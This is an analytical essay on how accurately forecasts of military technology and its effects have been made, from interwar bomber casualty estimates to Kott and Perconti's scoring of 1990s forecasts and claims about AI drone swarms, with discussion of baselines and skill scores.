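# Forecasting the Military Impact of AI: Which Questions Are Easy and Which Are Hard

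## What a forecast of military impact has to predict

Forecasting the military impact of a technology means predicting how a new weapon, sensor or computer system will affect the way forces fight, who wins, and whether wars start. Governments need these predictions because they decide now what to build for wars that may be twenty years away. Officers, scientists, novelists and think tanks have made such forecasts since at least the nineteenth century, and artificial intelligence (AI) is the latest subject.

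Two assessments of past military forecasts seem to conflict. Lawrence Freedman, a historian of strategy at King's College London, began his book on the future of war by reading earlier attempts to predict it. "By and large they got it wrong", he said in a talk that the Carnegie Council published as *The Future of War* (2017). A harsher line associated with his book, "virtually without exception, they get it wrong", comes from Robert Scales, a retired US Army general whom Freedman quotes with approval, as the reviewer for Reaction noted. Yet Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, scored a set of forecasts from the 1990s at about 76% accurate, and some of those forecasts came from a project that Scales had run.

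Both verdicts can be right because they are about different things. Kott and Perconti asked whether a machine existed and worked, and deliberately left out whether armies had bought it in large numbers or whether it had changed a war. Freedman was mostly interested in how wars begin, unfold and end.

### Freedman's argument

Freedman (2017), in *The Future of War*, grants that people have foreseen machines. H. G. Wells described the tank and the atomic bomb before either existed. Freedman explains that hardware is easier to anticipate than politics because people usually had some idea of what engineers were developing. Politics depends on choices that nobody has made yet. In 2011 five Norwegian researchers built a statistical model of civil conflict from factors such as population, youth unemployment and economic development, and predicted that the share of countries in conflict would halve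 by 2050. Their data stopped in 2010 and their study did not mention Syria. By late 2012, with Syria at war, one of the project's leaders conceded that the model also had to include democratisation.

Freedman finds that the most common error among writers on future war is faith in a decisive first blow. Prussia beat the French army at Sedan in a single day in 1870, and German planners tried to repeat this in 1914. In 1941 Germany surprised the Soviet Union and Japan surprised the United States at Pearl Harbor. Both attacks achieved their immediate aims, but the attackers were completely defeated in the end. These writers gave far less thought to what happens when the first blow fails to finish the opponent and alliances, economic strength and public endurance start to matter.

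Michael Brown and Pavneet Singh, who worked with the Pentagon's outreach office in Silicon Valley, disagree. In *Book Review Roundtable*, a set of replies that opens with Schake's, they argue that over the past 150 years superior technology has brought decisive victory, as it did against Iraq in 1991. They attribute the stalemates in Korea and Vietnam to American leaders who would not use all the technology they had. That exception weakens their argument considerably. A forecaster who knew only what equipment each side had would have been wrong about both wars, because they would not have known how leaders would choose to use it.

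Schake raises a different problem, which is that some lone voices were right. One was Charles Dunlap, a military lawyer who in 1996 described how the United States would lose future wars. Walker Mills, reviewing the book for the Modern War Institute, adds that the bestsellers are usually not the most predictive works. Freedman was judging a prominent literature, chosen for what it reveals about the fears of its time, so his verdict is not a hit rate that can be compared with the 76% figure.

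### Six questions inside one claim

Any claim about a weapon's impact bundles several predictions together. Six questions are enough to separate them.

*Performance* is how well the machine does in tests, as measured by things like its range, speed, accuracy or error rate. One question about performance is whether a drone's software can recognise a tank under a camouflage net nine times in ten.

*Fielding* covers when forces will have the machine and how many they will have. Scales (2018), in *Forecasting the Future of Warfare*, gives the example of Army After Next, the US Army study of war in 2025 that he led in the 1990s. Its ideas fed into Future Combat Systems, a programme built around lighter vehicles. The essential technologies were not ready in 2000. Most matured about twelve years later, after the programme had ended at a cost of $18 billion. Scales still thinks the concepts were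 about right and blames the timing.

*Adoption* means which states and armed groups start using the weapon, and how fast. Scales's team forecast adoption when it warned that an adaptive enemy would acquire its own precision weapons.

*Employment* is how forces organise, train and fight with the machine. Shortly before the First World War, Arthur Conan Doyle wrote a story in which submarines sink passenger ships. According to the reviewer in Military History and Heritage Victoria's *The Future of War*, British admirals dismissed it because they thought no civilised nation would do such a thing, not because of any engineering objection. German submarines were sinking passenger ships within a year of the war's outbreak.

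*Response* is what opponents do to counter the weapon, either by technical means, such as jamming the radio link between a drone and its pilot, or by changing how they fight. In a passage quoted in Karnavas's *Book Review*, Freedman observes that one side rarely kept a technology to itself, and that when it did hold a lead, its adversaries found ways to limit the effects.

*Effect* is what the weapon changes in battles, in the length and outcome of wars, and in the risk that war begins. These effects can differ sharply, as when Japan's attack on Pearl Harbor succeeded but Japan lost the war. E-International Relations' *Review* summarises Freedman as saying that knowing the technology helps predict how a future war might be fought, but not who will fight it, when, where or why.

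### Drone swarms and the tank

The claim "AI drone swarms will make tanks obsolete by 2035" is worth taking seriously. Semafor's *NATO is falling behind in global arms race* (2026) lists drone-centred warfare among the challenges now facing militaries worldwide. But nobody could score the claim as it stands, because "swarm", "make" and "obsolete" can each mean several things. Here is one way to split it.

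| Question | Checkable statement |
|---|---|
| Performance | By 2032, in a trial with jamming, 50 drones that divide the targets among themselves, with no human steering them, disable eight of ten moving tanks. |
| Fielding | By 2033, at least one army has 10,000 such drones in its combat units. |
| Adoption | By 2034, ten states and two non-state armed groups have them. |
| Employment | By 2034, three armies train brigades to stop an armoured attack with swarms as their main weapon. |
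| Response | Through 2035, no army finds a defence, whether jammers, guns or new tactics, that stops more than half of a swarm. |
| Effect | By 2035, attackers with tanks take ground no more often than attackers without them, and no major army orders new tanks. |

A referee could mark each statement true or false, which matters more than the exact thresholds. Those are arbitrary, and an enthusiast and a sceptic could disagree about every one.

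Suppose the drones pass their trial, factories deliver them, ten states and two armed groups acquire them, and three armies train with them. Other armies then fit guns and jammers to their vehicles and stop four drones in five. Four statements have come true, but the tank is still in service. Or suppose that no good defence appears, but armies keep buying tanks because infantry attacking without them does even worse. Five statements have then come true, but the headline is still false, because a drone that can destroy a tank cannot necessarily do a tank's job. Gulf News' *Mayhem through the centuries* reports a related point from Freedman, that drones in general bring tactical advantages but it still takes armies to hold territory.

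The headline could also come true for the wrong reason. Cheap drones with human pilots, together with mines and artillery, might drive tanks off the battlefield before any swarm works. The forecaster would then get credit for the prediction even though its main mechanism had not caused the outcome.

A forecast that depends on six statements is much less likely to come true than any one of them. If each statement has an 80% chance of coming true, given that the ones before it have, all six come true with probability 0.8⁶, or about 26%. At 90% each, the probability is still only 53%. If five of the six come true, someone who scores each statement separately records 83%, while someone who scores only the headline records a failure. This difference in scoring explains much of the gap between Kott and Perconti's number and Freedman's verdict. For example, Kott and Perconti's list includes a 1990s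 forecast that swarms of armed drones would be able to destroy numerous ground targets, which covers the performance row and none of the other five.

Older forecasts have the same structure. In 1892 the British journal *Black and White* published a story about a coming European war that began with an assassination attempt on a Prince Ferdinand in the Balkans, similar to the event that triggered the First World War. But in the story, as The American Interest's *The Future of War* (2017) recounts, Britain and Germany fought France and Russia, so a planner who trusted it because of its opening would have prepared for the wrong enemy.

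### What makes a question easy or hard

A type of question counts as *easy* here if forecasters, using what people knew at the time, repeatedly beat a simple baseline, and as *hard* if they did not. A baseline is a rule that takes no insight to apply, such as predicting that things will stay as they are, that the trend of the last ten years will continue, or that a programme will be late because most programmes are.

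The baseline matters because a high raw score doesn't always show skill. If 80 of 100 weapons programmes arrive late, a rule that always predicts "late" is right 80 times. An expert who studies each programme and is right 75 times has done worse than the rule. A common measure of this difference is a skill score, (a − b) / (1 − b), where a is the share the forecaster got right and b is the share the rule got right. The expert's skill is (0.75 − 0.80) / 0.20, or −0.25. An accuracy of 76% means a skill of 0.52 if the rule would have scored 50%, and a skill of zero if the rule would also have scored 76%.

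Some questions lack a decent baseline. Estimating how often attackers with a given advantage win requires good records of many battles, but Connable (2026), in *Betting on blue*, judges the existing data on land warfare inadequate for forecasting. This lack of data especially hampers forecasts on questions of effect.

How hard a question is to forecast doesn't determine how much it matters. In the 1990s, an important question was whether armies would get unmanned aircraft that could watch a battlefield for hours. People who followed the engineering had good grounds to say yes. Assuming that things would stay as they were would have given the wrong answer. By contrast, nobody can beat a coin toss on whether a brigade will lose an odd or an even number of drones next March, but the answer has no practical importance.

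A single event can contain both types. Western intelligence agencies detected signs of a Russian attack on Ukraine from late 2021 and made their conclusions public (Cohen and O'Brien 2024, *The Russia-Ukraine War*). Experts then badly misjudged how the invasion would unfold. *Wars in the Next Decade* (Freedman 2019) describes a similar pattern in other recent crises, where observers had understood the underlying issues but the course of events depended partly on chance.

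The difficulty of a question may also change over time. Saku Panditharatne, a technology founder who contributed to Schake's roundtable, suggests that military uses become easier to foresee once people have worked out what a technology is for in the civilian economy. She argues that few people before 1914 expected trench warfare, whereas many between the wars imagined fighting in the air. Her example supports the claim for the use of aircraft, but much less for their effect. Freedman told the Carnegie Council that people assumed bombed civilians would panic and demand peace, although the First World War had provided no evidence for this.

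### Traps in judging old forecasts

Hindsight is an obvious obstacle to judging forecasts fairly. Freedman remarks that people sometimes saw events as inevitable in retrospect but rarely did so beforehand. A fair judge therefore has to ask what a forecaster could have known and credit a sensible 30% estimate even when the event did not happen. This is difficult if the judge remembers the signs that pointed to the actual outcome but has forgotten equally prominent ones that pointed elsewhere.

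Vague wording makes forecasts harder to judge in hindsight, because a reader can fit a loose statement to whatever happened. Scales invites readers to grade ten themes from his project, but one of them, making the speed of operational forces a national priority, is advice that no event could prove false. Kott and Perconti excluded phrases such as "growing role of information" because they were too vague to assess. That was reasonable, though it means a forecaster who hedges everything is never scored.

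People are also more likely to remember a confident general's spectacular error than a staff paper that correctly predicted slightly better radios. The bias can also favor successes. People remember that Wells predicted the atomic bomb and forget that he expected its horrors to bring about world government. Most lists of old forecasts also leave out false negatives, the developments that forecasters failed to predict. Scales admits that his team, working in 1996, "completely missed" the threat of global terrorism.

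Freedman found that writers on future war rarely meant to predict it. They wanted governments to spend more, change priorities or avert a disaster. *The Battle of Dorking*, an 1871 pamphlet about a German invasion of England, was really a complaint about the state of the British army. Scales says the US Navy's annual strategic game lost its credibility because the Navy used every game to prove the need for aircraft carriers. Forecasters may also want to save money. The Heritage Foundation opinion piece *Next Big War Won’t be like Current Ones* accuses experts of predicting a future of drones and special forces because it would be cheaper than one of tanks and bombers. Its author opposed that shift, and so also had a side in the budget fight. A motive doesn't prove a forecast wrong, but it is a reason to look for forecasts that went against their makers' interests.

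Warnings are also hard to judge afterward, because people may act to prevent the predicted event. In 2004 the political scientist Graham Allison called nuclear terrorism within a decade almost inevitable unless governments took the steps he recommended. No such attack came, but that alone does not show whether he was wrong about the danger or governments did enough of what he recommended.

### Three kinds of claim about AI

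An *autonomous weapon*, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. One example is a munition that circles over an area until its software recognises a radar, then dives on it. Whether such a weapon can tell a tank from a tractor is a question of performance. Whether it will transform war also depends on how quickly opponents learn to fool it and whether commanders trust it enough to use it.

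*AI-enabled command* is the use of AI to fuse reports, propose targets, draft plans or advise commanders. Its performance is hard to separate from its employment, because the value of a good recommendation and the danger of a bad one both depend on how readily the staff accepts what the AI recommends. Kunertova (2026) argues in *How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare* that military AI creates more room for human error and miscalculation without creating new kinds of vulnerability. She also argues that victory will require dominance of the electromagnetic spectrum, which an opponent will contest.

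*Strategic stability* is a condition in which no nuclear-armed state feels pressure to strike first, even in a crisis. It depends largely on second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after suffering a nuclear attack. Strategists in the 1950s and early 1960s worried constantly about a disarming first strike, although Freedman thinks one was conceivable for only a moment in the early 1960s. AI revives the worry because better sensors and software might find hidden missiles or submarines, and faster warnings might rush leaders into a decision. No two states have ever fought a nuclear war with each other, so forecasters have no record of outcomes from which to build a baseline for AI's gravest possible effect.

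## Long-range forecasts that were later scored

Forecasts about machines can be scored by checking, for example, whether a device predicted in the 1990s now exists. Few researchers have scored forecasts more than twenty years old. Kott and Perconti, then the chief scientist and the director of the US Army Research Laboratory, scored the forecasts in a group of works about warfare in 2020.

### How 81 forecasts scored 76%

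Kott and Perconti took statements from five sources: a 1991 adventure novel by an Army intelligence officer, a magazine article, a think-tank report, papers from Scales's Army After Next project, and a book by Michael O'Hanlon, a defence analyst at the Brookings Institution. O'Hanlon's book supplied 33 statements, more than any other source. After merging duplicates, they had 81 statements.

Ten scientists judged the statements. All were senior civilian employees of the US Army with doctorates and 20 to 30 years of experience. They worked independently and could skip statements outside their fields, so each statement got between four and ten ratings, with 637 ratings in total. Ratings could fall anywhere from 0 (not true at all) to 1 (entirely true), but most were 0 or 1. Where the experts disagreed, Kott and Perconti chose the prevailing rating instead of simply averaging, and gave extra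 weight to the experts who knew the field best.

Kott and Perconti judged whether a forecast had come true by technology readiness level (TRL), a nine-point scale of maturity. At level 8 a complete system has passed its tests, and at level 9 it has also worked in real operations. They required only level 8, because reaching level 9 depends on whether there is a war in which to use the system. They also accepted any system that was on sale or in experimental use. One working system in any technologically developed country was enough.

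The mean score was 0.76, but it varied a lot by category.

| Category | Statements | Mean score |
|---|---|---|
| Line-of-sight weapons | 9 | 0.50 |
| Non-line-of-sight weapons | 12 | 0.75 |
| Protection | 3 | 0.67 |
| Platforms (vehicles, aircraft) | 19 | 0.66 |
| Cyber and electronic warfare | 8 | 0.94 |
| Sensing and information collection | 14 | 0.95 |
| Command and control | 16 | 0.81 |

The first four categories are physical technologies, with a combined mean of 0.65, and the other three are information technologies, with a mean of 0.87. If every statement that scored at least 0.5 counts as correct, the forecasters got 36 of 38 information statements right and 30 of 43 physical ones. Kott and Perconti's significance test gives p = 0.0044, so a gap this large would appear by chance less than once in 200 times if the two groups were equally predictable. If a half-true statement counts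 as wrong, the gap narrows to 32 of 38 against 27 of 43, with p = 0.035. The threshold matters for statements such as the forecast that a combat aircraft would use a tilt-rotor, which six of the seven experts who rated it scored at exactly 0.5.

Kott and Perconti also report that 89% of the statements pointed to a line of research that had advanced and was still being funded. They made this judgement themselves, while running a laboratory that does such research, so it deserves less weight than the experts' ratings. *How accurate is forecasting of military technologies?* (Kott and Perconti, 2025), which restates the result for the NATO Defense College, puts the accuracy at "76% or better", depending on the definition.

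### Problems with the 76%

Kott and Perconti removed the forecasters' caveats. If a forecaster wrote that a technology might be available by 2020 provided the research went well, they recorded a prediction that it would be. This was hard on O'Hanlon, who had discussed his uncertainties at length. It also means nobody can use the results to check whether events that a forecaster thought 60% likely happened about 60% of the time.

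The lack of a baseline is a bigger problem. Of the 81 statements, 76 predict that something new will exist, and only five, all from O'Hanlon, predict that it won't. The score is therefore close to the share of predicted technologies that somebody eventually built. To measure skill, a scorer also needs technologies that the same forecasters considered and rejected. A small study that Kott and Perconti cite had this design. In 1981, forecasters sorted 18 scenarios about mental health care into nine that they expected by 2011 and nine that they did not, and 13 turned out as predicted. Tossing a coin would have got nine right on average, so 13 is evidence of some skill.

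A forecaster in the 1990s might also have done well with a simple rule, predicting that every project already under way in military laboratories would work, because major American weapons programmes take about two decades to go from concept to first use. O'Hanlon comes close to recommending this rule in *A Retrospective on the So-Called Revolution in Military Affairs, 2000-2020*, noting that researchers were already working on the F-35 fighter and the Virginia-class submarine in 2000. Nobody has scored the rule, so we don't know whether the actual forecasters beat it, or by how much.

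The gap between information and physical technologies may also be partly a matter of wording. "Multispectral sensors will be available" is a very easy forecast to fulfil, while one of the physical statements has an aircraft carrying a light combat vehicle, with its crew inside, for more than 1,500 km. The line-of-sight category could not have scored 1, because it contains both forecasts that aircraft would carry lasers and electromagnetic guns and O'Hanlon's forecasts that no ground or air platform would have either. At most seven of those nine statements could be true, which caps the category at 0.78. Several of the command statements are versions of one idea, a shared digital picture of the battlefield, so the 38 information statements are not independent tests, and the p-values make the evidence look stronger than it is.

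Kott and Perconti think the most serious gap in their study is that they did not count false negatives. They also left out nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, and anything purely naval or airborne, because their expertise was in ground warfare. The 76% result therefore applies only to ground equipment that someone had anticipated.

### Why another study found 14%

Fye and colleagues (2013), whose work Kott and Perconti review, found that 38–39% of technology forecasts succeeded at horizons of up to ten years and only 14% at 11 years or more. They used a very different scoring rule. Each forecast named a year, and it succeeded only if the event happened within 30% of the forecast's horizon before or after that year. For example, a forecast made in 2000 about 2020 had a 20-year horizon, so the event had to happen within six years of 2020, between 2014 and 2026.

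Suppose that someone in 2000 predicted ten technologies for 2020. Five arrive between 2003 and 2013, two between 2014 and 2020, one in 2023, and two never arrive. Kott and Perconti would count seven successes (70%), because seven of the technologies existed by 2020. Fye and colleagues would count three (30%), because the five early arrivals fell outside their window around 2020 and the 2023 arrival fell inside it.

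The rule can't explain the whole difference, because the two teams also scored different forecasts. Fye and colleagues discarded forecasts with horizons longer than 20 years as outliers, while Kott and Perconti's horizons run from 20 to about 30 years. TechCast, a long-running forecasting project, reported a better record, with average errors of +3/−1 years on ten-year forecasts of when a technology would reach 30% adoption in industrialised countries. An error of three years would just pass Fye's test. But the project apparently relied on expert opinion to decide when a technology had reached that level, which leaves more room for generous scoring than a dated event does.

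Anyone who buys weapons needs to know when a technology will be ready. Kott (2019), in *The Future of War Technology Whispers to Us From the Past*, argues that planners in the 1990s should have predicted that the technology for Future Combat Systems was decades away. His study with Perconti gives little support for this, because they tested whether technologies existed by the end of a long period, not whether forecasters could tell which would arrive early or late within it.

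### Forecasts from 1967 for the year 2000

In 1967 the nuclear strategist Herman Kahn and his co-author Anthony Wiener published *The Year 2000*, which lists 100 technical innovations they considered very likely by 2000. Richard Albright later asked eight experts to rate each one on a scale from 1 ("Bingo") to 5 ("What?"), where 2 meant a good prediction that had come true and 3 meant "not yet". He counted a forecast as accurate if its average rating was 2 or lower. About 45% of the forecasts met this standard, according to *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from “The Year 2000”* (Muehlhauser 2016), a check made for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy.

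Albright's rule can fail a forecast that most of the panel thought had come true. If five experts give a forecast a 2 and three give it a 3, the average is 2.375 and the forecast fails. Kott and Perconti, who went with the prevailing view, would probably have passed it.

Even so, the pattern by field is similar. Albright judged about 80% of the computer and communications forecasts correct, but fewer than half of those in other fields. The best-rated forecasts include widespread business use of computers and satellite broadcasts direct to homes. The four worst include human hibernation, the use of nuclear explosives for mining, and cheap, reasonably effective ground-based defence against ballistic missiles.

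Kahn and Wiener were also far too confident. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95% of the estimates on their list. This could be read as something weaker than a probability, so Muehlhauser also looked at their list of "less likely" innovations. Kahn and Wiener called these even-money bets, give or take a factor of five, which means odds between 1:5 and 5:1, or probabilities between 17% and 83%. This implies that they gave the "very likely" innovations probabilities above 83%, yet under half of those happened. Muehlhauser is more cautious about how good the forecasts were than about their overconfidence, because nobody had asked other experts in 1967 to judge the same list.

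Albright attributes the success of the computer forecasts to the fact that computing power was already rising steadily, and its cost falling, in 1967. The arithmetic makes this plausible. Suppose a new device needs a component to improve a hundredfold. If the component's performance doubles every two years, this takes about 13 years. If the forecaster has misjudged the pace and it doubles only every three years, it takes 20, so the device still arrives within a 20-year horizon. The same improvement would take about a century for a physical measure that doubles every 15 years.

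The 15-year figure comes from Kott, who compared weapons from the longbow to the modern tank. He measured the kinetic energy each could direct at a target per unit of time and per unit of the weapon's mass. This measure doubled about every 60 years until the 1830s and about every 15 years afterwards. He argues that numbers of this kind may be even easier to forecast than new features. That may be true, but he fitted the curve to data he already had, so it isn't an example of a successful forecast. New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026) offers some broader support. It describes a project, later extended for the Pentagon, that checked 310 forecasts and found quantitative methods more accurate than others.

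### O'Hanlon's A-minus

The "revolution in military affairs" in O'Hanlon's title was a 1990s belief that computers, sensors and precision weapons were about to transform warfare. He argued against it in 2000 by examining 29 technologies one at a time. He predicted that by 2020 two of them, computer hardware and software, would make revolutionary progress, meaning that forces could do important things they previously could not attempt. He predicted "high" progress, an improvement of perhaps 50 to 100%, in eight others, and moderate progress, an improvement of at most a few tens of percent, in the remaining 19. In 2018 he reviewed these predictions and gave himself an A-minus.

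His revised table shows a weaker record, with 19 of the 29 ratings unchanged. He changed all eight "high" ratings, raising robotics to "revolutionary" and lowering the other seven, including chemical sensors and nonlethal weapons, to "moderate." Radar and missiles progressed more than he had expected. By his revised ratings, 24 of the 29 technologies progressed moderately, so always predicting "moderate" would have been right 24 times, compared with his 19. His skill score relative to that rule is (19 − 24) / (29 − 24), or −1.

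This is a bit unfair to O'Hanlon. He identified two of the three revolutions, while the rule would have missed all three, and that would matter far more to a defence ministry than a correct forecast about jet fuel. He was also right that most military technology would improve slowly. His forecasts were strongest where physics set a limit. For example, he disputed some enthusiasts' expectation that new sensors would make the oceans transparent, arguing that light and radio waves tend not to get through more than 100 to 200 metres of water.

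His results also suggest that information technology can be harder to forecast than other technologies. He had to revise five of his 11 ratings for sensors, computers and communications, and five of the other 18. This is probably because he was forecasting the pace of improvement. Predicting whether a radio will be 20% or 80% better is much harder than predicting that a better one will exist.

Two of his misses are more instructive than the count. He looked at robotics technologies separately and so underestimated the effect of combining small processors, sensors and aircraft. The September 11 attacks then gave the American military an urgent reason to arm drones, which nobody could have foreseen by studying engines or batteries. He expected the progress in computers but not the vulnerability that came with it. Armed forces put computers into nearly everything they owned and for years gave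 little thought to how an enemy might hack them. He suggests this vulnerability may be the most consequential change of the period, but it does not count against him in the table because it was not one of his 29 technologies.

### Railguns and lasers

A railgun uses a powerful magnetic field instead of explosive propellant to drive a projectile along two parallel rails. Its backers at the US Office of Naval Research and in industry called it transformational and game-changing. Prototypes fired projectiles at hypersonic speeds, but the US Navy cancelled the programme in 2021 after spending about $500 million over fifteen years, as the journal article *On Optimism About New Military Technologies* recounts. Heat quickly wore out the barrels, the huge power demand slowed the rate of fire, and ships could not spare enough electricity.

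These problems are typical of physical weapons. A single shot proves that the principle works, but a ship needs a gun that can fire all day. Doubling a projectile's speed takes at least four times the energy, because energy rises with the square of speed. The rails must also survive the stress of every shot. Software can improve without rebuilding a ship's power plant.

High-energy lasers have a similar problem with heat. Yehoshua Kalisky, a researcher at Israel's Institute for National Security Studies, told Globes that the current type of laser is only about 30% efficient (*What happened to Iron Beam?*). He put the power of Israel's Iron Beam at roughly 100 kilowatts. At 30% efficiency, it would draw about 333 kilowatts and have to shed 233 of them as heat. A 500-kilowatt version would have to shed nearly 1.2 megawatts and would need larger cooling equipment.

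The US Airborne Laser, a chemical laser in a modified Boeing 747, was designed to destroy ballistic missiles just after launch. Sheila Widnall, a former Air Force secretary, suggested that it might belong in the same league as the atomic bomb and the jet engine. The laser reached the megawatt class, but the Pentagon mothballed it in 2011. Robert Gates, the defence secretary, objected that it would have required a fleet of 747s circling slowly inside enemy airspace. A forecaster could have spotted this operational problem without knowing anything about optics.

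*On Optimism About New Military Technologies* (2026) adds that nobody had yet documented an operational battlefield kill with a laser. This looks wrong. In May 2025, the Israel Ministry of Defense's *Israel MOD, Israeli Air Force, and Rafael Reveal* (2025) announced that soldiers using prototype lasers had intercepted "scores" of threats during the war. The Jerusalem Post's *Israel to expand Iron Beam use as laser system* puts the number at around 40 Hezbollah drones in autumn 2024. Cook's *Laser shoots down Russian drone in world first, says Ukraine* (2026) reports that an adviser to Ukraine's presidential office announced in November that a laser with a range of about one kilometre had destroyed a jet-powered Russian drone. If the Israeli account is right, this was not a world first, because Israel's interceptions came two years earlier. All of these reports come from governments with a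 reason to advertise success, but two armed forces now describe lasers that work in combat.

Israel's Iron Beam laser met the test of performance in 2024, but Israel was still struggling to field it two years later. The manufacturer, Rafael, delivered the first system in December 2025, and its chairman estimated that making it operational would take several days. Zomer (2026) reported in *Iron Beam delivered to IDF, but ‘game-changing’ laser shield remains offline* that it still was not operational by August 2026 and that the defence ministry had ordered no more units. Each shot costs only a few shekels, but the system is expensive. The air force told The Jerusalem Post that it had made less use of the laser in the 2026 war with Iran because it would need 14 batteries to have a significant effect. By November the newspaper's sources were describing strong progress in building more.

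Lasers also show how much a verdict depends on the scorer. Take a forecast from 1996 that ground forces would shoot down drones with lasers by 2020. If the first such kills came in 2024, the forecast would be a miss under Kott and Perconti's deadline but a hit under Fye's rule, which allows an error of 30% of the 24-year horizon, or about seven years. O'Hanlon leaves his forecast of only moderate progress in lasers unchanged in his table, although he notes that forces had put small lasers on ground vehicles by 2018. Kott and Perconti list his view as a flat statement that ground and air platforms would have no laser weapons, which even an experimental deployment would make false.

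O'Hanlon rated railguns and lasers correctly in 2000, at least by his own later judgement. Most of the glowing descriptions of these weapons came from programme managers, contractors and officials, who needed money or support for their projects. This suggests that ambitious physical weapons are not especially hard to forecast. "Not within twenty years" would have been a good default, and people outside the programmes could see that.

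### Does the evidence support Amara's law?

The futurist Roy Amara held that people overestimate the effect of a technology in the short run and underestimate it in the long run. *On Optimism About New Military Technologies* endorses this view and uses GPS, the satellite navigation system, as its example. In 1977 government auditors complained that the military had never formally established a need for the system. In the 1991 Gulf War a portable receiver weighed eight kilograms. Today nearly every American vehicle, ship and missile depends on GPS.

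The example supports only half of the law, because the auditors were sceptical and underestimated GPS from the start. GPS also succeeded, and the article acknowledges that people hear little about technologies that turned out not to be worth the trouble. A fair test of the law would need a list of technologies drawn up before anyone knew which would matter.

In the scored lists, errors don't switch between overestimates and underestimates as the horizon lengthens. Kahn and Wiener's forecasts were still too high after 33 years, when neither human hibernation nor mining with nuclear explosives was in use. O'Hanlon's 20-year ratings were too high for seven technologies and too low for three. His worst underestimates, in robotics and cyber vulnerability, both came from cheap computing. The direction of the error seems to depend more on the kind of technology than on the number of years. In Fye's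 figures, success falls at longer horizons, but a success rate doesn't show whether the forecasters were too optimistic or too pessimistic.

These lists also mostly record whether devices appeared or how much they improved, whereas Amara was talking about effects. Kathleen Hicks, a former US deputy secretary of defence, has pointed out that the main military uses of electricity were in radios, radar, satellites and guided weapons, several steps removed from the original discovery, rather than in electrocuting enemy soldiers.

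## Forecasts about the bomber, 1921 to 1945

Between the world wars, writers and planners predicted what bombers would do to cities and whether governments would surrender as a result. The scored lists of devices mostly leave out such questions about effects. The British government also made a numerical forecast, and officials later counted the bombs and the casualties, so each factor in the calculation can be checked.

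### Three arguments for the bomber

The Italian general Giulio Douhet (1921), in *The Command of the Air*, made the boldest case for the bomber. He assumed that 100 kilograms of explosives, incendiaries or poison gas would destroy everything within 25 metres. A circle 500 metres across has 100 times the area, so destroying it would take ten tons of active material plus ten tons of metal casing, which ten aircraft could deliver at two tons each. A fleet of 1,000 bombers, with half its squadrons flying each day, could therefore destroy 50 such areas daily. Douhet also expected the bombing to break the population's will to resist.

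Douhet also used arithmetic to argue against defence. If an attacker could strike any of 20 places, he reasoned, a defender who didn't know which would have to station a force equal to the attacker's at each one. He concluded that the only real protection was to destroy the enemy's aircraft, air bases and aircraft factories first, and so win what he called command of the air.

Stanley Baldwin made much the same forecast in the House of Commons on 10 November 1932, when he warned that "the bomber will always get through" (Hansard, *House Of Commons*, 1932). He was not prime minister at the time, as the historian Brett Holman points out on his blog, Airminded, but he had been twice and would be again. He argued that defenders would have to search tens or hundreds of cubic miles of sky, perhaps full of cloud. He said the only defence was to kill the enemy's women and children faster than the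 enemy killed yours. He wanted the countries with air forces to work out whether they could abolish them, and was not asking for more bombers. *The Bomber Will Always Get Through* (2008), in Air & Space Forces Magazine, counts the speech among the most misunderstood in history.

The US Air Corps Tactical School, which trained air officers, had a translation of Douhet by 1923, but its instructors developed a different plan. Douhet thought bombing could never match the accuracy of artillery and didn't need to, because its targets would be large. The instructors of the 1930s wanted to hit particular factories, power stations and rail junctions from high altitude in daylight. They reasoned that an industrial economy depends on a few vital parts and would stop working without them. They expected bombers in tight formation, each with several machine guns, to protect one another without fighter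 escorts.

Smithsonian's *American Military Aviation in the Interwar Years and After* (2024) finds both cognitive bias and technological ambition in American air doctrine. That may be right, but in 1935 someone could support unescorted bombers without much bias. The new B-17 bomber flew about as fast as the fighters then in American service, and no fighter had the range to escort it. The instructors were wrong to assume that both conditions would last.

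Forecasts about the aircraft held up fairly well. Douhet expected bombers to carry more than ten tons before long, and by 1945 a British Lancaster could drop a single bomb of about that weight. Baldwin was right that countries would bomb each other's cities whatever agreements they had signed, but wrong to expect the same of poison gas. British planners in 1938 allowed for gas to make up a quarter of the tonnage, but neither Germany nor Britain dropped any on the other's cities.

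### How planners arrived at 1.8 million casualties

In *The Expected Attack*, a chapter of the official history of Britain's wartime social policy, Titmuss (1950) explains how the government estimated the scale of German bombing. In 1937 the Air Staff expected Germany to have 1,710 bombers by April 1939, able to drop 2,250 tons a day. They subtracted a third for attacks on France, leaving 1,500 tons, and then made further deductions for weather, accidents and British defences to reach 644 tons a day.

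The Air Staff estimated casualties per ton of bombs from 18 German raids on London in 1917–18. The two daylight raids had caused 121 casualties per ton and the 16 night raids had caused 52. The staff settled on 50 per ton for crowded areas, a third of them deaths. The rate for the whole country was much lower, at 16 per ton (4,820 casualties from about 300 tons).

In 1937 the Committee of Imperial Defence, which coordinated British war planning, assumed that an attack would last 60 days and might kill 600,000 people and injure 1.2 million, as Titmuss recounts in *The Expected Consequences*. He doesn't show the multiplication, but 600 tons a day × 50 casualties per ton × 60 days gives 1.8 million, the combined total of dead and injured. Using all 644 tons would give 1.93 million.

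Two appendices to the same history, *Weight of Bombs dropped on the United Kingdom during 1939–45* and *Civilian Casualties in Gt. Britain caused by enemy action during 1939–45*, let readers compare each factor with the record for 1940 and 1941, the two years of heaviest bombing.

| Factor | Forecast | 1940–41 | Forecast ÷ record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tons per day | 600 | 78 | 7.7 |
| Days | 60 | 731 | 0.08 |
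| Total tons | 36,000 | 57,000 | 0.63 |
| Casualties per ton | 50 | 3.2 | 15.5 |
| Total casualties | 1,800,000 | 183,500 | 9.8 |

The Germans dropped more bombs than the committee had assumed, but over two years instead of two months. The committee had overestimated the daily tonnage but underestimated the duration by a larger factor, so its overestimate of casualties came entirely from the casualty rate it assumed. In *Arithmetic of Stress*, Titmuss compares the forecasts with events and also blames mainly the casualty rate.

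The rate was wrong for two reasons. Titmuss found that a ton of high explosive dropped at night on a large British city killed or injured 15 to 20 people, so 50 was about three times too high even for the cities it was meant for. The planners also applied this city rate to every bomb. Only about 8,200 of the 57,000 tons landed in the London region, and many of the rest fell where few people lived. Even within London, a ton caused about 20 casualties in the most crowded districts and 2.9 in the least crowded. The second mistake made the estimate too high by a factor of about five, more than the first did.

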